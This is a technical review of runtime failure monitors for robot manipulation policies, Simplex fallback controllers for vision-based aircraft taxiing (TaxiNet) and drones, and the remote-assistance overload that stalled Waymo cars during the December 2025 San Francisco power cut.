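A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by stopping halfway or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, uses STAC to detect erratic behaviour and a vision-language model to detect failure to make progress. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, a delay that Agia and colleagues accept because a stalled robot seldom needs urgent attention, whereas an erratic one may hit something. An alarm from either part stops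 the robot.

The table shows the results for the simulated box task, where most failures were erratic, and for a real robot that pushed a chair.

| Test | Measure | STAC | Video model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | Failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box | Successful runs stopped | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair | Failures caught | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair | Successful runs stopped | 10% | 0% | 10% |

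The video model helped most in simulated tests where the policy usually failed to make progress. STAC alone caught 44% of failures there, while Sentinel caught 93% with a false alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of video in the box test, it flagged every run, including the successful ones.

The chair test had only ten failed and ten successful runs. The monitor caught all ten failures, but at 95% confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. STAC's advantage over simpler measures depended on the task. In the box test, STAC was 96% accurate, while two measures based on the diffusion model's own errors were 94% and 95% accurate. STAC had a clearer lead when the robot pushed a T-shaped block, a task with several good ways to proceed. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict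 them.

### FIPER

FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, tries to predict failures. It scores how unfamiliar an observation is by applying random network distillation to the policy's features, and it calculates the entropy of the sampled actions as a second score. It sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. An unfamiliar scene that the policy can handle should raise only the first score, and a brief hesitation in a familiar scene should raise only the second.

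The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The chair test used Sentinel's recordings. The table gives averages over the five tasks and also includes LogpZO, an OOD detector that models how likely the observed features are. Detection time is a fraction of the time limit and covers only the failures the monitor caught.

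| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| LogpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Random network distillation alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |

STAC was slow to detect failures partly because it sums its score from the start of the run. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so their totals eventually pass the threshold whether or not the robot did anything unusual. FIPER avoids this by using a short window.

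Requiring both warnings greatly reduced FIPER's false alarms. When either warning was enough, it caught every failure but also stopped 95% of successful runs. When it required both, it caught 91% of failures and stopped 35% of successful runs. The researchers chose each monitor's window and type of threshold by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

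Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two parts is triggered, so their false alarms can add up. FIPER requires both of its parts to be triggered, which means it can miss failures that trigger only one. For example, a policy that confidently puts a cup in the wrong place produces low entropy, so FIPER may miss the failure even if the scene is very unusual.

### Conformal calibration

Sentinel and FIPER both use conformal calibration to set thresholds from successful runs alone. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these. If the robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions, all 20 runs are equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run triggers a false alarm only if its score exceeds those of the other 19, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

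The argument works for any score, however crude. With n successful calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). The real tasks in the Sentinel and FIPER tests had ten calibration runs each, so the guaranteed rate can't be below about 9%.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded. If the recorded runs went unusually smoothly, the alarm level will be too low. With 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the monitor will stop more than 10% of successful runs.

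The calculation has to treat each run as a unit. A simpler method sets a separate threshold for each step, such as the score that 95% of successful runs stay below at that step, but this gives each run many chances to exceed a threshold. If 20 steps were independent, 64% of successful runs would cause at least one false alarm. The real figure is lower because scores at neighbouring steps are similar. FIPER's main results still use thresholds of this kind, which its guarantee doesn't cover. With a conformal threshold that also varies over time, FIPER raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs but detected only 72% of failures.

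### False alarms in new conditions and missed failures

The guarantee assumes that the new run is comparable with the calibration runs. If the robot moves to a darker room, even its successful runs may have higher scores, which would make false alarms more common. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect in 14 repetitions of an experiment with simulated tasks. Thresholds based on the highest score in each run met their false-alarm targets in 57–71% of repetitions on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. Thresholds can miss their targets even on familiar tasks because the guarantee holds on average, not for every set of calibration runs.

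The calibration also puts no limit on missed failures, because it uses no failed runs. A monitor that scored runs at random would have the same 5% guarantee on false alarms after calibration on 19 runs, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate their own monitor, VLA-TuG, on failed runs as well. Their procedure searches for a threshold that limits false alarms and catches a required share of failures before they happen. In 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target, the data supported no such threshold and the procedure returned none. When it returned one, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40–86% of cases and the detection target in 57–90%. The limit on missed failures applies only to failures like those in the recordings, so this approach only partly meets the aim of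 catching unknown ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false if the policy is good. Let π be the share of runs that fail, β the share of failures that the monitor catches and α the share of successful runs that it stops. The probability that an alarm is correct is

πβ / ( πβ + (1 − π)α )

If a monitor detects 90% of failures (β) and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs (α), about half of its alarms are correct when the policy fails in 5% of runs, but only 15% are correct when it fails in 1%. Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on the consequences of each alarm, and *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

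One way to address distribution shift is to calibrate the monitor on runs under altered conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions, ran the policy again, and used these runs to train and calibrate a monitor. On a real robot running the π0 policy, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. With the π0-FAST policy, the monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

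*OGAM* (2026) reports better results for a narrower shift, in which only the wording of the instruction changes. Its monitor tracks the policy's attention to objects in the scene. Across four policies, it caught 87–100% of failures and stopped 3–5% of successful runs. *OGAM* notes that these observed rates don't establish a bound.

### OOD detectors on the π0.5 policy

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for the π0.5 policy on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks in which the policy succeeded 40% of the time. The table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

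| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.535 | 0.704 |
| LogpZO | 0.618 | 0.674 |
| Random network distillation | 0.628 | 0.551 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.642 | 0.616 |
| STAC | 0.615 | 0.591 |
| SAFE-MLP, a trained failure classifier | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.856 | 0.713 |

The five OOD detectors at the top were only modestly better than chance, even though Park and colleagues gave them data from both failed and successful runs. The same researchers developed Hide-and-Seek and ran all the baselines themselves. Hide-and-Seek had a large lead on familiar tasks, but on new tasks it was only 0.009 ahead of the nearest-neighbour detector, whose score varied by about 0.07 between training runs.

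Hide-and-Seek learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. A simple classifier would label every step of a failed run as a failure, including the many steps before anything went wrong. Hide-and-Seek instead compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one, using the loss

max( 0, m − max s_failed + max s_successful )

where m is the margin by which the failed run's peak should exceed the other. A second loss raises the scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run above those before it. Neither requires anyone to mark when the failure began.

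OOD detectors did better in some of the other tests. On a real robot arm running π0.5, LogpZO reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on familiar kitchen tasks and 0.84 on new ones, but only 0.70 and 0.66 on the corresponding cube tasks. Hide-and-Seek scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on all four sets of tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues found a sharper drop on new tasks. They scored monitors by the share of failures each one caught before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20% on this measure. When the test required a manipulation skill absent from training, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 71% to 16%. The score of VLA-TuG, which learns from the steps before each failure and ignores those after it, fell from 68% to 39%.

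### ReAP

These monitors judge the current situation or the policy's uncertainty about what to do. A robot may be in a perfectly ordinary position and still be about to knock over a glass. ReAP, by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also predicts what a proposed action will lead to before the robot carries it out:

1. A vision network converts the camera images into a short list of numbers, z.
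2. A detector converts z into a current risk between 0 and 1.
3. The policy proposes a series of actions, and a predictor estimates what z will be after them.
4. The same detector converts the predicted z into a future risk.
5. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk passes its own threshold.

The training data include failed runs, but nobody has to mark when they went wrong. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.

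Liu and colleagues' main measure is time-weighted accuracy, which gives an alarm halfway through a failed run half as much credit as one at the start. The table compares ReAP with the best competing monitor on each measure in four simulated settings.

| Policy and tasks | ReAP, time-weighted | Best competitor | ReAP, balanced accuracy | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.701 | 0.622 | 0.770 | 0.808 |
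| π0, LIBERO | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.701 | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.779 | 0.636 |

ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy in all four settings, but another monitor has higher balanced accuracy in three of them. With OpenVLA, FIPER classified more runs correctly, but it detected failures on average 81% of the way through a run, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting missed failures as 100%. An operator who can still prevent damage in the first half of a run may prefer ReAP despite its extra mistakes.

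The predictor seems to use the proposed action. Replacing that action with one from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's time-weighted accuracy from 0.683 to 0.618. π0.5 took 67 milliseconds to choose an action, and checking it added about 14. With STAC or FIPER, the total was about 224 milliseconds, because both methods sample many actions.

In tests on a real robot, the ReAP monitor had the best time-weighted accuracy on plate stacking and cube picking, but the SAFE-MLP monitor did slightly better on cloth folding. The robot carried on after each alarm so that the researchers could compare all the monitors on the same runs, so the tests don't show how many failures the alarms would have prevented.

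Published scores for the same method also vary between research groups. With OpenVLA on the same group of LIBERO tasks, Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.72 for random network distillation, while Park and colleagues measured 0.53 on familiar tasks and 0.51 on new ones. For SAFE-MLP, Liu and colleagues measured 0.69, while Park and colleagues measured 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The two groups used different data splits and alarm levels, and these choices changed the scores by more than many of the competing methods differ from each other.

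## Fallback controllers in aircraft and driverless cars

In the tests of the ReAP monitor, the robot carried on after each alarm. In service, an alarm has to trigger a safer action early enough for that action to work. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture for this. A learned controller normally runs the system, and a switch passes control to a simpler fallback controller when the monitor detects danger.

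*Certified Control* (2021) explains when the switch should act. Engineers define the safe states, such as every position on a runway. They then work out the recovery region, the smaller set of states from which the fallback can always regain control without leaving the safe ones. The switch acts at the edge of the recovery region, while the system is still safe. The idea also applies to controllers without neural networks. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

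*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. For an aircraft on the ground, slowing down and stopping may be enough, and a controller that only stops the aircraft is easier to verify than one that reads camera images.

### When the switch must act

Suppose an aircraft may move up to 8 metres from the centreline of a taxiway. A fault makes it drift sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the drift, and the fallback takes 3 seconds to correct it. If the aircraft keeps drifting at full speed until the correction is complete, it moves another 3.5 metres. The switch must therefore act by

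8 − 1 × (0.5 + 3) = 4.5 metres

If the aircraft drifts sideways at 2 metres per second, the switching point moves in to 1 metre from the centreline, where ordinary steering errors would trigger it repeatedly. Above about 2.3 metres per second, the fallback is too slow even if the drift starts on the centreline. Taxiing more slowly helps because it slows the drift. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 11.5 degrees away from the centreline drifts at 1 metre per second. At 2.5 metres per second, it would drift at 0.5 metres per second.

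The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of position. If that measurement can be wrong by 1 metre, the switch must act by 3.5 metres. A measurement from the learned component may be useless. If a faulty network estimates that the aircraft is 1 metre from the centreline when it is really 7 metres away, a switch that relies on the network won't act.

A fallback may also fail because the controller starts planning it too late. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a planner that keeps an escape route available before anything goes wrong. In one simulated drone flight, the planner kept a recovery area on one side of a road within reach and slowed the drone. It switched to an area on the other side only after it found a path across. The simpler method in the comparison waited for the fault and then planned from the last position estimate. These drone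 simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

Some useful fallbacks, such as model-predictive control, are hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system can keep the last plan that passed the check and return to it if a new one fails. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. However, the check has to predict where each plan leads, so an error in its model of the aircraft could let an unsafe plan pass.

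### The conditions that misled TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller turns the estimates into steering commands. The learned part is therefore a predictor, as in Fugu.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position, which could be up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in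 9.1%. The difficult starting positions make these figures a poor estimate of performance in service, but the researchers could use the failures to find out what misled the network:

- In the dim light of early morning, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline.
- About 1,450 metres along the runway, another runway crossed it and hid the markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered off completely.
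- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and performance fluctuated sharply. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator.

The researchers then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures were caused by the network's errors and not the steering controller.

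Retraining on the same number of images from more varied conditions raised the success rate to 82% and cut the share of runs that left the runway to 3.9%. Another version, trained on a more evenly spread sample, succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still handled the crossing poorly. Fremont and colleagues therefore gave the crossing a larger share of the training images, much as slow connections were given a larger share of Plume's training.

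### Proofs with a simplified camera

To prove that TaxiNet keeps an aircraft on the runway, researchers need a mathematical model of the images its camera will record. Nobody has a complete model for a real airport, so researchers use simplified ones, and each result holds only for the images or errors its model includes.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its errors. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly 67.5% of the time when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, but only 51.6% when it was pointing to the right. A program combined these probabilities with a simple model of the aircraft's movement to calculate the chance of it drifting more than 8 metres or turning more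 than 35 degrees. They could also calculate confidence intervals, but only for four steps of movement within a two-hour limit.

They assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as the 11,108 in the table, so the result doesn't account for distribution shift. The model also draws a new error independently at each step. If an aircraft keeps pointing to the right, the chance of five wrong headings in a row is 0.484⁵, or 2.7%. But a shadow that stays in view could cause the same error in all five images, and the real chance could then be much higher. The Zurich drone team avoided this problem by using error curves that persisted during each simulated flight.

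Another approach keeps the network but replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues did this in 2022. They trained a generative network to produce runway images for any position and heading, with two extra numbers to represent all other variation. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, divided the possible starting states into 128 × 128 cells, and analysed the combined system with standard verification tools. Such a proof covers every image the smaller network can generate, but not a shadow or crossing runway that the network can't reproduce.

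*SAVER* (2024) instead adds random noise to every pixel. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off course, and taxis for 100 metres. The analysis, which requires 381 samples, found that TaxiNet could not bring the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90% likelihood. Random noise only partly models the failures in the flight simulator, because a shadow changes a whole area of the image at once.

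*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculates which starting states lead an aircraft off the runway and compares them with those for an aircraft whose controller always receives the correct position. In morning light, TaxiNet caused most of its additional failures near the runway's edges. These failures are difficult for a fallback controller to handle because an aircraft near the edge has the least room to recover.

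### Monitors and fallbacks for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and on these the network's accuracy was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% on all images. The system takes another picture after each rejection and goes to a safe state after ten rejections in a row.

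In the analysis, this monitor made dangerous errors less likely, and the system very rarely had to stop. The low rate of stopping depends heavily on treating the images as independent. If each image has a 17.9% chance of being rejected, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about one in 30 million. In a lasting shadow, the monitor might reject every image, and the aircraft would then stop far more often than the analysis predicts.

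*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) combines a failure detector with a fallback that slows the aircraft after each warning. TaxiNet takes over again when the detector accepts an image, but repeated warnings can bring the aircraft to a stop. In two simulated examples, the aircraft left the runway under TaxiNet alone but stayed on it with the fallback. The complete system ran 25 times a second, compared with 33 for TaxiNet alone, so the detector added little delay. The study assumes that the aircraft has another, noisy measurement of its position and heading whenever the detector raises an alarm. An operator would need to get that measurement from a source that doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera.

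Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, demonstrated a fuller Simplex arrangement on Boeing's taxiing platform. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes several monitors that use conventional algorithms. Some can check for inconsistent outputs from the network, while others can check directly whether the aircraft is still on the runway. The system also has to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

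In the demonstration, Collins Aerospace gave the learned component a simulated defect, and the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe, as Cofer describes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. This is good evidence that the switch and the fallback can work together, but a defect chosen for a demonstration doesn't show how many unexpected failures the monitors would detect. In its slides, Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component.

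Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated learned taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan. The demonstration was part of Boeing's work with the European aviation regulator on rules for AI that affects safety.

### A learned supervisor with limited authority

Engineers can also run a learned component and a conventional controller together all the time, but limit how much the learned part can change. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas tested this on an octorotor, a drone with eight propellers, in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (2024). A conventional controller calculates the velocity needed to reach the next waypoint. Every half second, a learned policy adjusts that velocity by at most 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction to counteract the wind.

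The limit rules out extreme outputs, but it doesn't guarantee a small error in position. Suppose the conventional controller commands a correction of 0.5 metres per second for every metre of error. If the learned policy kept adding 1 metre per second in the wrong direction, the two would balance when the drone was 2 metres from its path.

Coursey and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with randomly varied wind and flight direction. They then made five real flights, estimated the wind during each, and repeated the flights in the simulator. Four of the flights followed a path shaped like the letter E, and the fifth followed a longer path with more complex turns.

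| Measure | E-shaped path, simulated | E-shaped path, real | Longer path, simulated | Longer path, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from path (m) | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| Maximum distance from path (m) | 2.00 | 4.62 | 2.04 | 4.99 |
| Time more than 2 m from path (%) | 0 | 15.9 | 0.2 | 20.7 |
| Time more than 5 m from path (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average distance from the path more than doubled on the real drone. Coursey and colleagues consider this acceptable for many uses because no flight went more than 5 metres from its path. But the limit in the simulated flights was 2 metres, and on the longer path the real drone came within 2 centimetres of the 5-metre limit.

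One likely cause is that the simulated drone faced the same way throughout the flight, whereas the real autopilot turned the drone towards each new waypoint. To find where the measurements differed, the researchers trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct simulated flight data, then applied it to the real data. Its reconstruction errors were largest when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one. Most of this mismatch disappeared when they left out the drone's compass heading and rate of turn. The real drone also had a different airframe and flight software, so the heading may not explain the whole gap in performance.

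The policy usually adjusted the velocity against the estimated wind, as its designers intended. However, they made no real flights with the conventional controller alone. The results therefore measure the gap between simulation and reality for the combined system, but don't show whether the learned part improved the real flights or made them worse.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

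An aircraft's fallback is usually on board, but a fleet of driverless cars can share a remote one. When the software in a Waymo car is uncertain, it can request advice from a remote assistance team, but the software keeps driving the car. A power cut strained this arrangement on 20 December 2025, when it affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The power cut caused a surge in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

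Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark signals, since the count can include stops caused by heavy traffic or the erratic behaviour of other drivers.

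Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops among 829 cars. A summary of a later city hearing by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, which is close to the number of stops rather than cars.

Waymo blames the stops on slow responses from the remote team, and neither Waymo nor the city attributes them to a fault in a learned component. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed, which could have cut cars off from the team, but Waymo does not mention this as a cause in its accounts.

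### How requests from a fleet add up

The number of people a fleet keeps busy depends on how often its cars ask for help and how long each answer takes:

people busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

If 1,000 cars each make one 30-second request an hour, they occupy about eight people on average. If the requests are independent, a team of 17 would be large enough more than 99% of the time. In a power cut, however, the cars need help for the same reason and at the same time. If each car made one request every two minutes, they would occupy 250 people on average.

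A smaller team would quickly fall behind. If 70 people each take 30 seconds per answer, together they answer 140 requests a minute. With 1,000 cars, each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes. If a car drives for two minutes before its next request, it stands still for the other five, so more than 700 of the cars would be stationary at any moment.

Waymo's staffing shows why the number of requests matters. The company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that about half of them were in the Philippines and that some of the American agents handled emergencies. If all 70 only answered 30-second requests, they could handle one from each car about every 21 minutes. That may be enough on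 a normal day, but a power cut in one city could take up most of the team's time.

### A safe stop that blocks the road

A driverless car that stops when it is uncertain can endanger other people, even if stopping is reasonable for that car alone. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of a power cut in San Francisco, compared with six the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews, including a crew on its way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

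Emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo too. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. The hotline and the remote assistance team were both overloaded on the evening when the city most needed Waymo to move its cars.

The city's records also suggest that problems began earlier than Waymo's account implies. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but SFMTA reports that a car blocked firefighters at about 2:20 p.m. and that dispatchers began calling the hotline at around 3 p.m. Both accounts can be true if those early cases were unrelated to dark signals. SFMTA warns that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

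Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, remote teams may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. Advising each car separately may not be enough, because a car with permission to go still can't move if another car is stopped in front of it.

### Changes after the power cut

Waymo made two changes that deal directly with the overload. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so they can respond sooner. They can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. According to SFCTA, Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

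Fewer confirmations reduce the load but remove a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle dark signals, though Waymo doesn't say how many of them needed a person's approval or how many near misses occurred. Waymo could test the change by comparing the decisions its cars would have made alone with the answers people gave.

SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with each fleet's size, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them. A power cut would be a useful scenario because the company could measure how quickly requests rise and how long cars wait as fewer staff are available.

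The state has since allowed Waymo to expand. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, after staff asked for more information about its procedures during major disruptions. San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the San Francisco power cut, but staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. Another state agency decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads, so the approval is not a finding on what caused the stops in December.

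A different problem affected several Waymo cars at once during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that they had to be towed after getting stuck in heavy traffic, and that Waymo said their batteries had run flat. Faster answers from remote staff can't move a car with a flat battery, so a fleet also needs enough people and tow trucks to clear the road. A bill in Congress would make companies accountable for their emergency hotlines and for training first responders.
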